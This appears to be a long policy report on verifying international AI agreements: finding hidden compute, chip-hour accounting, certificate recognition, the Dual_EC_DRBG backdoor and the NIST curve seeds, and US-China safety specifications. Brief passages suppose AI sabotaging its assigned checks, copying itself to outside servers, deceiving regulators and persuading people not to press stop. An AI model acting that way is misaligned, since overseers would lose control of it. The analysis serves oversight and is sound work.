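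Scher and Thiergart (2024) are less hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think searching for buildings may work if the parties care only about sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. But a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres around the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most data-centre computing is not for AI.

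Small sites matter because a developer may be able to spread one training run across many of them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that doing so will reduce efficiency only slightly. It concludes that an agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Hidden sites will also get smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, on top of the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. If both trends continue for two years, a project that needs 6 megawatts today will need

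$$\frac{6}{(1.6\times3)^2}\approx0.26\text{ megawatts},$$

which is the consumption of about 240 homes.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips. If every chip were registered, a secret cluster would show up as missing chips even if nobody saw the building. The main gap is the millions of chips companies bought before any register existed.

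The table compares the main ways of finding a hidden site. The lead times come from Scher and Thiergart. The ratings come from Baker and colleagues, who class a method as supplementary if it covers too little or if a determined state could clearly evade it.

| Method | Lead time | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and inspecting chip factories | Under a year | Main method | Millions of chips are already in use |
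| Satellite images, visible and infrared | Under a year | Supplementary | They don't show which chips are inside |
| Tracing payments | Under a year | Supplementary | A state can forge documents |
| Visiting suspected sites | Immediate, given access | Supplementary | Inspectors need to know where to go |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Under a year | Main method | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
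| National intelligence | Under a year for human sources | Main method | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction. Infrared images may also reveal one in use, because its temperature hardly changes between day and night. Epoch AI, a research group, already uses satellite images to estimate the power of the largest AI data centres, partly from the cooling equipment outside. But the owners of these sites build them openly and often advertise them, so measuring them successfully is little evidence that satellites could find a small cluster inside an ordinary warehouse.

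The weaker methods can still help by making concealment more complicated. Baker and colleagues give the example of an undersea data centre, which satellites would not detect. Only a few companies know how to build one, and each has employees who might report the contract. Suppliers of other specialised equipment could also disclose their sales to inspectors.

### Staff who might talk

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice an undeclared system, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

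Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is $1-0.99^{287}$, or about 94 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 18 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful if they all fear the same police.

To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that the employer regularly send relevant staff to an office guarded by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also read their employer's declarations on a screen that neither government's representative could see, and point out anything false. Otherwise, someone who knows what a cluster was doing last month might not realise that the declaration says something different. Informants would be rewarded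 only if their reports were independently confirmed, to discourage false accusations.

Inspectors could also interview staff who don't intend to inform on anyone, and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared AI systems without the suspected state's cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. A small country without such an agency might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would have a strong motive to expose the other. But the small country would have trouble judging an accusation if the accuser kept the evidence secret.

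Experts disagree about how far to rely on people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers of checking, each of which could in principle cover everything. Harack and colleagues consider methods based on staff too unreliable to support an agreement alone, though they like that states could set them up quickly. The more cautious view looks better as AI does more of the work in AI laboratories, because a secret project may need fewer people.

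### Accounting for every chip-hour

At a declared data centre, inspectors know how many chips there are but have to find out whether the operator has reported all the work. Compute accounting treats the chips' time much as a nuclear inspector treats plutonium:

$$\text{unexplained chip-hours}=\text{chips}\times\text{hours}-\text{declared work}-\text{idle time}$$

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs took 6.1 million and the chips were idle for 0.8 million, 0.3 million are unexplained. That is 4 per cent of the total, but it equals about 417 chips working all month. If each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, those 417 chips would perform about $4.3\times10^{23}$ operations. An operator with the same number of unexplained chip-hours every month would exceed the $10^{24}$ limit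 in MIRI's draft agreement during the third month.

Electricity meters and cameras can show how long the chips were active, but it is much harder to establish how long the declared jobs needed. Inspectors can rerun a sample to confirm that a job took place, but the time it took depends on how efficiently the operator used the chips. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's theoretical maximum.

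If the operator claims 40 per cent efficiency but achieves 50, each job takes a fifth less time than declared. This hides 1.22 million of the 6.1 million chip-hours, about four times the visible gap. If inspectors assume that everyone achieves 50 per cent, an honest operator who achieves 40 will appear to have 1.22 million unexplained chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate the best realistic efficiency for each kind of job and help honest operators reach it. Inspectors could also use sensors to compare a chip's power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. Scher and Thiergart suggest recording that pattern while inspectors have temporary access to the code, so that they know what the chip is doing. A precise system might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper, but measurement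 error could hide smaller jobs.

Inspectors could instead restrict what undeclared work can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and slowing the connections between groups so much that they can pass text but not the huge volumes of data that training usually needs. In one of their examples, 16,384 chips secretly training a model would process about 1,250 tokens a second, even if data compression improved a hundredfold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model processed about 2.6 million a second in training. Scher and Thiergart think this restriction would take less than two years to introduce and wouldn't require access to anyone's code, though it might prevent the chips from generating images and video.

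Slow connections are a promising way to enforce a limit on training, but they would do little to enforce a safety-proof clause. They are designed to let people keep using finished models, and the clause forbids deploying a finished model without a proof.

According to Harack and colleagues, states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. In one version of their plan, devices in the network record a fingerprint of all the data that passes through. A jointly guarded data centre in neutral territory then tests the data without revealing it to either side. Engineers might build the network devices within months, but Harack and colleagues leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to install them everywhere.

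### Combining weak evidence

No single method of finding hidden sites is reliable, so inspectors would combine several. Suppose they have five, each with a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular site. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.7^5\approx0.83.$$

The methods probably aren't independent. A closed military base, for example, keeps out inspectors, hides purchases in a secret budget and employs people who have already sworn not to talk. Suppose that 40 per cent of hidden sites are beyond the reach of all five methods, while each method has a 50 per cent chance of noticing any of the others. Each method still finds 30 per cent of sites on average, but together they find only

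$$0.6\times(1-0.5^5)\approx0.58.$$

Even 58 per cent is too optimistic if the state knows which sites are out of reach, because it will choose one of them. A sixth method would add almost nothing if it failed at the same bases, so the parties would gain more from one that works there, such as tracking chips before they arrive.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 buildings, five of which contain hidden AI clusters, and each method wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. If the methods are independent and one alarm is enough to justify a visit, inspectors will find about four of the five clusters but also flag about 960 buildings that contain none. At the OPCW's recent rate of 200 inspections a year, an AI agency would need nearly five years to visit them all.

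Requiring two methods to agree cuts the false alarms to about 38. It also cuts the chance of finding each real cluster from 83 to 47 per cent, so inspectors would expect to find two or three of the five. The right balance depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If the first step is a routine request for an explanation, as Baker and colleagues recommend, the agency can tolerate many false alarms. It can then investigate the unexplained cases and, in an emergency, demand that the operator switch off some chips until the matter is settled. A government that had to shut down a hospital's or bank's computers over a false alarm would cooperate much less the next time.

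### When a few chips are enough

Most work on finding undeclared AI systems concerns clusters of thousands of chips running for months. Baker and colleagues chose that scale partly to avoid spying on ordinary computer users, since 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

That gap is more serious for a safety-proof clause than for a limit on training, because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Meta used about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations and up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the finished model takes up 405 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100s, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory. The server uses about 10 kilowatts, as much as nine American homes.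 Training the model on that server alone would have taken more than 350 years at 40 per cent efficiency.

A state that already has an unproved model therefore doesn't need to build anything that a satellite could see. It might have trained the model legally, since the clause restricts only deployment, and then copied the file to a server elsewhere. Perhaps five people would know. If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of them would is about 5 per cent.

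Inspectors who found an undeclared server could not tell from its power use and heat whether its model had a safety proof. Negotiators can avoid this problem for larger sites by making it a violation not to declare a site, whatever is running there. Inspectors would then only have to show that the chips existed. The rule would need a minimum size, or it would also cover gaming computers.

Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring how people use a model may be possible only if its weights stay in a few heavily guarded data centres from the start. Preparing to protect the weights from the most capable states could take years, and doing so would not help with models whose weights anyone can already download.

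The clause would be much easier to enforce against a company that serves an unproved model to millions of customers than against an intelligence agency that runs one for itself. A large public service needs many chips, and its users know it exists. If negotiators want to forbid even one secret copy, they will have to rely mostly on informants and intelligence, and accept that some violations will go undetected.

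### What the sceptics say

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that current prototypes for monitoring declared chips would probably be ineffective. Slow connections hamper training only if the chips need to exchange a lot of data. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, much of the work is running the model, which can be done over slow connections. A developer could do that work on declared chips, so an undeclared site would have less to do and could be smaller and harder to find. Monitoring of declared chips and searches for undeclared sites could therefore each look adequate alone but fail when a developer splits the work between the two.

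AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler remedy, sending human auditors into the laboratories. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, and auditors could examine these records. This could expose a disguised training run without any new hardware. But the auditors would see a rival's most valuable secrets, and they could only visit laboratories they knew about.

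To counter scattered secret sites, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recommends finding and tracking nearly all existing AI chips as soon as an agreement starts, so that few remain to hide. A large secret network would also need technicians to visit tens of thousands of locations, and the state could never be sure that none of them would report it. The United States and China could each demand inspections, either at random or on suspicion. This argument is convincing for a network big enough to train a frontier model, but not for a single server running a copy of one.

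Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *If you can't trust then verify* describes Cankaya's draft proposal for letting adversaries check what happens inside each other's data centres. He stresses that many of its parts still need extensive work. Research funding was also scarce when Baker and colleagues wrote. They list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEGs in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware, a small fraction of the IAEA's annual budget for nuclear verification.

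Advances in AI could also weaken the checks. The strongest present-day attacker that Scher and Thiergart consider is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A state with AI that matches human experts might use the equivalent of 100,000 of them, and equipment designed to resist today's attackers would be slow to replace. Inspectors could use AI too. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors to examine a rival's code and then wiping their memories, which is impossible with human inspectors. Both governments would first have to trust the auditor, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI might sabotage the checks assigned to it.

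## Whose certificates governments accept: the Common Criteria and cryptographic standards

Even if inspectors found every AI system, governments would still have to decide whether to accept one another's evidence that those systems were safe. They already make a similar decision about computer security. A company that wants to sell firewalls or smart cards to several governments can have a laboratory in one country evaluate its product against an international standard called the Common Criteria. Other governments then recognise the resulting certificate under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). But general recognition covers only assurance levels well below those that call for formal methods.

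### From a protection profile to a certificate

For a firewall, the process starts with a protection profile, in which government agencies, often with help from manufacturers and laboratories, list the security requirements for that type of product. The manufacturer then writes a security target, which explains what its firewall does and how it meets the profile. A licensed laboratory tests the firewall, studies its design and reports to a national certification body. If that body accepts the report, it issues a certificate and publishes a summary.

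Laboratories usually do this work commercially, so the certification body must make sure they stay impartial. Under CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), governments also planned to assess one another's certification bodies about every five years. The American scheme is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service. NSA (2023) calls the laboratories independent but also says they work "in tandem with vendors".

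CCRA's *Common Criteria* lists seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Semi-formal methods describe a product in a notation with fixed rules, and formal methods describe it in mathematics that allows proof.

| Level | What the evaluation involves | General recognition from 2000 | General recognition since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Testing of functions | Yes | Yes |
| EAL2 | Testing informed by the product's structure | Yes | Yes |
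| EAL3 | Methodical testing and checking | Yes | Only with a collaborative profile |
| EAL4 | Methodical design, testing and review | Yes | Only with a collaborative profile |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design, with testing | No | No |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design, with testing | No | No |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design, with testing | No | No |

Even EAL7 requires formal verification only of the design, whereas the seL4 kernel's engineers also proved properties of its code. A level measures only how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, so a firewall could reach EAL7 with a security target that left out the attack its buyers feared most.

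### Where recognition stops

Thirteen countries started the arrangement in 2000 and agreed to recognise certificates up to EAL4. A revision in September 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL2, as BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains. Members recognise higher levels, up to EAL4, only if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which experts from several countries have written together.

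Governments that want to rely on higher levels need separate agreements. Under one, SOG-IS (2010), a group of European governments recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable list of certificates, includes a French certificate from May 2026 for smart-card software at EAL5+. Under the CCRA, a government outside Europe has to recognise that evaluation only up to EAL2.

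CCRA (2012) gives a practical reason for the change. All the members agreed that collaborative profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, and they wanted the profiles to serve as "tools for fair competition". Two nations objected to the EAL2 limit for evaluations without such a profile. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by atsec, a company that sells evaluations, says more bluntly that some nations had apparently concluded they could no longer trust other nations' certificates at the levels they used to accept. The two accounts fit together, since a government that gets stricter results from its own laboratories than from foreign ones has reason to doubt the foreign ones.

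The new rule put unusual products at a disadvantage. As atsec (2012) pointed out, a manufacturer may have no collaborative profile to follow because its product is new, and other countries then recognise its certificate only up to EAL2. The Common Criteria describe that level as providing "a low to moderate level of independently assured security". Frontier AI developers would face this problem constantly, because they would keep finding uses for which nobody had yet agreed a profile.

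Mutual recognition stops below the levels that require formal methods, even though a proof is the most repeatable kind of evidence. This is probably because members exchange certificates but keep the underlying evidence at home. The laboratory's full report goes to its own national body, and nobody may pass a company's secrets to another government without the company's written consent. A foreign government therefore has to trust the laboratory, however good the proof was. This is a strong objection to a treaty in which national regulators merely certify that an AI system has a valid safety proof, but a much weaker objection to one that lets other governments run the proof checker themselves.

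The members also risk little, because the arrangement has no legal force and a government can refuse a foreign certificate for a system that handles classified information. Under a safety-proof clause, governments would be expected to accept foreign evidence about the systems they worry about most.

### Who belongs

The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to CCRA's *News and Events*. Half issue certificates, and the rest only recognise them. Britain moved from issuing certificates to only recognising them in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products had become less relevant to security as a whole and that British demand for certificates was limited.

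India issues certificates and Pakistan recognises them, so membership doesn't require friendly relations. But neither China nor Russia is on the CCRA membership list. Both have published versions of the Common Criteria as national standards, which shows that governments can specify security requirements in the same way without accepting each other's judgement about whether they have been met. Joining might also be difficult, because under the 2000 text a new participant needs the consent of every existing one, and a country that wants to issue certificates must let the others observe its certification work.

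### A random number generator with a hidden key

The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signed the arrangement for the United States in 2000. They have also worked together on cryptographic standards used worldwide. The most notorious was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with the NSA's backing. Computers need random numbers to make secret keys, so an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can often read the messages.

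The generator uses two published points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator has a secret number $s$. It outputs most of the first coordinate of $sQ$, then uses the first coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number.

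Whoever chose the two points could have started with a number $d$ and set $P=dQ$. In that case,

$$d(sQ)=s(dQ)=sP.$$

An eavesdropper can use this to predict the generator, but only if they know $d$. In the usual version, the output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities, multiplies each candidate point by $d$, and checks the results against the next output. The correct result is the generator's next secret number, which determines all later outputs.

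Two researchers at Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013, news reports based on leaked documents described a $250-million-a-year NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems and influence standards. According to *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), the reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. NIST soon advised people to stop using it and withdrew it in 2014.

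In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) states as fact that the NSA put in a backdoor, while Aarne and Petrie call it speculation. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published $d$.

Formal verification of the software would not have helped, because the weakness was in two constants that such a proof takes as given. Even if a programmer had proved that a program implemented Dual_EC_DRBG exactly as written, anyone with $d$ could still have predicted its output.

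### The seeds that nobody could explain

The affair also revived doubts about an older standard. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and people also use these curves to encrypt traffic. For each curve, a standard formula scrambles a 160-bit string, called a seed, to determine one of the coefficients, so the designer cannot choose that coefficient directly. But a designer who secretly knew how to break certain curves could have tried different seeds until the formula produced one of those curves.

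The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. According to the best-known story, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made them by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgot the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the answer, described in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. The reward had grown to $12,288, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity.

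Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reported that the company's AI model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The program starts the generator with the time in seconds, then tries each successive 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gives a usable curve. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock stood at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

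Nobody has to take Anthropic's word for this. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program from the same recipe and getting the published seeds. A coincidence is out of the question. Even if Anthropic had searched a trillion candidates, about $2^{40}$, the chance of matching one particular 160-bit seed by luck would be

$$\frac{2^{40}}{2^{160}}=2^{-120}.$$

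A cryptographer in Beijing can check the recipe as easily as one in San Francisco.

The recipe also limits how far the NSA could have steered the result. There are about 63 million seconds in two years. Suppose that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. It would then have had about

$$63{,}000{,}000\times16\approx1{,}000{,}000{,}000\approx2^{30}$$

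options. Bernstein and Lange had earlier described a way to exploit about $2^{70}$ options, a trillion times as many, to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda concludes that the new finding rules this out. To be worth searching for with only a billion options, a weakness would have to affect something like one curve in a billion or more, and researchers would have had to miss it for over 25 years.

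The program produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda allowed for 16 curves to account for this.

A few lines of documentation in 1997 would have prevented most of the suspicion about the curves. Most specialists had trusted them all along, but the suspicion lasted 26 years. By the time it was resolved, engineers were already planning to replace the curves with methods that resist quantum computers.

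### What a rival might suspect in a safety proof

A government that has rechecked a rival's safety proof may still distrust whoever wrote the specification, chose the numbers in the world model or built the tools. For example, American engineers might write a world model for power-grid software that assumes demand never changes by more than 5 per cent in a second. Chinese engineers could rerun the proof and find it valid, but still wonder whether an American agency knows how to change demand by 6 per cent in a second, perhaps by switching off millions of internet-connected air conditioners at once. The proof wouldn't cover how the software behaved after such a change.

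A state might also want a loophole for its own use, and could propose a specification that its own unsafe system would pass. In both cases, the most expert state is best able to hide something, so its rivals have the most reason to refuse its drafts, even drafts that hide nothing. This would be a serious obstacle to a treaty, because a few countries have most of the experts who could write the specifications.

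### Giving reasons for every choice

An obvious remedy for the problem with the seeds is to publish how the author arrived at every number. Aarne and Petrie recommend this kind of review for AI hardware, though they think a sufficiently suspicious state might still insist on a new design.

Reasons can also be made to order. In 2005 a group called Brainpool published curves whose seeds came from the digits of $\pi$ and $e$, which nobody at the NSA could have influenced. But a designer has many respectable recipes to choose from. With 16 famous constants, 8 scrambling formulas, 8 ways of writing a number down and 16 ways of moving on to the next candidate, the designer would have

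$$16\times8\times8\times16=16{,}384$$

curves available, each with a perfectly good explanation. Reviewers should therefore ask how many other choices the author could have defended, as well as whether the published reason makes sense.

When a number can be arbitrary, as a seed can, two governments could remove this freedom by choosing the number together. Each picks a random number, publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and reveals the number only after seeing the other's fingerprint. They then combine the two numbers to make the seed. Neither can steer the result, because each commits to its number before learning the other's. A government that disliked the outcome could still refuse to reveal its number, but everyone would see the refusal.

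Most numbers in a safety proof have to be accurate, so they cannot be chosen at random. The proof's author can publish the measurements behind a limit such as 5 per cent and let foreign engineers repeat them. If the two sides still disagree, the developer could prove the system safe for every value that either side considers plausible. That proof would be harder, and perhaps impossible, but neither side would have to accept a number chosen by the other.

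### Checkers written by the other side

Distrust of tools is easier to deal with, because each government can write its own proof checker. Its programmers should work from the published rules of the logic, not from anyone else's code, so that they don't copy its mistakes.

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, about one false proof in a million gets past both. But if a tenth of each checker's errors come from a shared mistake, such as a misprint in the published rules, about one in 10,000 gets past both. A hostile developer would look for those shared mistakes, so the rules need as much scrutiny as the checkers.

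A government could keep its proof checker secret so that rivals couldn't search it for bugs. But that government might then reject a sound proof for political reasons and blame the secret program. The treaty could prevent this by requiring any government that rejects a proof to name the first step that fails. Other governments could then check that step, by hand if necessary.

A flaw would be easier to hide in the program that turns an AI system's code into the formula to be proved. That program is usually much larger than the checker because it has to represent everything the code can do, and an error in it would produce a valid proof about the wrong behaviour. Each side would need its own version of this program too, and the two versions would have to produce equivalent formulas from the same code.

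None of this protects against a loophole in the specification. The 2014 revision of the CCRA is somewhat encouraging here, because members recognise certificates up to a higher assurance level when experts from several countries have written the requirements together. However, China and Russia are not members.

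## Agreeing on a safety specification: the United States and China

A clause requiring safety proofs would achieve little without the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models. Their governments have discussed AI risks but don't appear to have drafted a shared safety specification. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

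### What the summits have produced

A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the May summit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. Officials from both countries, who had first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, held new talks in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Trump was less keen in public, saying on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Within two days, both governments had announced the new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

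*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are almost identical, but the American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump uses SI as a new name for all AI, while most researchers use superintelligence only for systems far more capable than people. In a treaty, this difference could determine whether a rule covers every chatbot or no existing system.

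The incident channel is also undefined. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a model copied itself to an outside server and its developer deleted the copy within an hour, one government might report a near miss while the other might consider it too minor to mention.

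On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help them prepare for a specification, because engineers can't compare test results until they agree on what each test measures.

After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump said both leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also spoke against strong regulation that day. According to the Chinese account of the meeting in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

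The most specific result is the presidents' agreement, as Bessent described it the next day, that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he spoke more narrowly of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target would violate the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a general approves every strike or approves a whole campaign in advance. Xiong's account doesn't mention a military agreement.

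Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How much a specification would have to settle

Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of safety specifications, from level 0 to level 7, gives a rough idea of how much the two governments would have to agree on. It could be applied, for example, to a model that answers questions about biology.

Near the bottom of the scale, people judge the model's behaviour. The two governments could appoint a joint panel, show it 1,000 answers and ask which are dangerous. They would need to agree only on the panel and the sample, which is close to exchanging testing practices. But the panel's verdicts cover only those answers, and nobody can use them to prove anything about the next one. A developer could train another model to imitate the panel and then prove something about the scores that model gives, but the other government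 would have to trust that it stays accurate on questions the panel never saw.

Around level 3, experts write a rule by hand for one limited property, for example that the model never outputs a genetic sequence on a certain list. Both governments can read such a rule, and a program can apply it. The two governments would have to agree on the list and accept that the rule does not cover other dangers, such as practical advice on growing a pathogen.

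The United States and China would have to settle most of their political disagreements before they could write a specification at level 7, which covers everything humans might want. A realistic clause would therefore start with a few rules at about level 3, though the two countries would still have much to disagree about in those rules.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and the screening system that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest would reject dangerous orders. If $x$ is the sequence and $c$ is the customer, negotiators might write the rule as

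$$\text{ship}(x,c)\;\Rightarrow\;\big[x\notin L\ \text{ and }\ P_M(\text{harm}\mid x,c)\le r\big]\ \text{ or }\ (x,c)\in E.$$

The system may ship an order only if the sequence is not on the list of dangerous sequences, $L$, and the chance of serious harm, according to the biological model $M$, is no higher than the threshold $r$. Orders in the set of exemptions, $E$, may ship regardless. A proof would show that the system's code never breaks this rule. The two governments could disagree about what $L$, $M$, $r$ and $E$ should each be.

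The United States and China already use different lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The United States belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on them, and China does not. The two governments would also have to agree on how much of a DNA order must match a listed sequence before the supplier flags it. Under an American framework from 2024, suppliers were to look for matches at least 200 letters long, with the minimum due to fall to 50 letters in October 2026, but a 2025 executive order called for the framework to be revised or replaced. Screening for shorter matches catches smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but it also flags more harmless orders because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless ones. The anthrax bacterium, for example, shares most of its genes with common soil bacteria. A government might also know of a dangerous sequence from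 its own secret research and refuse to add it to a list that its rival could read.

The threshold is a political choice. Suppose suppliers ship 10 million orders a year. If the chance of harm from each order is at most one in a million, the expected number of harmful orders could be as high as

$$10{,}000{,}000\times10^{-6}=10\text{ a year}.$$

A threshold of one in ten billion would allow at most one in a thousand years, but the system would have to reject many more legitimate orders. A country with a large biotechnology industry would lose more from those rejections. "Harm" also needs a definition, because a threshold that is sensible for food poisoning would be reckless for a pandemic.

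The biological model matters most for sequences that nobody has listed. Suppose that the two governments agree on a threshold of one in 100 million but each uses its own model. The estimates in this table are invented:

| Order | American estimate of harm | Chinese estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial enzyme | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | Both ship it |
| Altered version of a known toxin | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | Only the American system ships it |
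| Protein unlike any known one | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | Only the Chinese system ships it |

Each developer could have a valid proof, and each government could still consider the other's system dangerous.

Such disagreements are likely because the science is uncertain. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins and other dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. That figure relies on computer predictions of which versions would work, because the researchers did not make the proteins.

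Exemptions would probably cause the worst arguments. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes, so a defence laboratory may legally order dangerous DNA to test a vaccine. But the convention has no inspectors, and the two governments have accused each other of suspicious biological work. If each government could exempt its own laboratories, the proof would still be valid however badly a government abused this power, because the rule allows any order in $E$. If neither could exempt anyone, both would probably refuse to sign, or their defence laboratories would make DNA on their own machines.

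The governments could get round some of these disagreements by applying both versions of the rule, so that the system ships an order only if both allow it. This is logically possible because both versions only forbid things, so a system can always satisfy both by refusing more orders. But applying both versions also gives each government a way to hurt the other's industry. For example, China could list a harmless sequence that an American company needs for a new vaccine, and say that it was being careful.

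### Rules that both governments might accept

Scientists from both countries have agreed on some possible prohibitions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao endorsed five "red lines". AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers or regulators about their ability to do any of these things.

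These are good subjects for negotiation, but words such as "undue", "substantially" and "seriously" leave the hard decisions open. At a later meeting in Venice, participants called on countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and fund independent research on checking safety claims. In their Shanghai statement of July 2025, they asked for red lines that states could verify. The signatories spoke for themselves and could not commit their governments.

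Loss of control is the most obvious shared concern. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control, and Bessent has said much the same for the United States. A limited rule might look like this:

```
for every run of the system:
    if an authorised person presses stop at time t,
    then no copy of the system is running after t + 10 seconds
```

Engineers could perhaps prove this for the machines in one data centre, but proving it for copies elsewhere would require a model of every computer the system might reach. The rule also wouldn't stop an AI from persuading the authorised person not to press the button.

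Both governments have reason to forbid AI from helping terrorists make mass-casualty weapons. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A Chinese *AI Safety Governance Framework* from September 2025 also covers the spread of knowledge about such weapons. A general rule against helping terrorists make them would raise all the problems of the DNA example and others, because a chatbot's answers can help an attacker without containing a dangerous DNA sequence.

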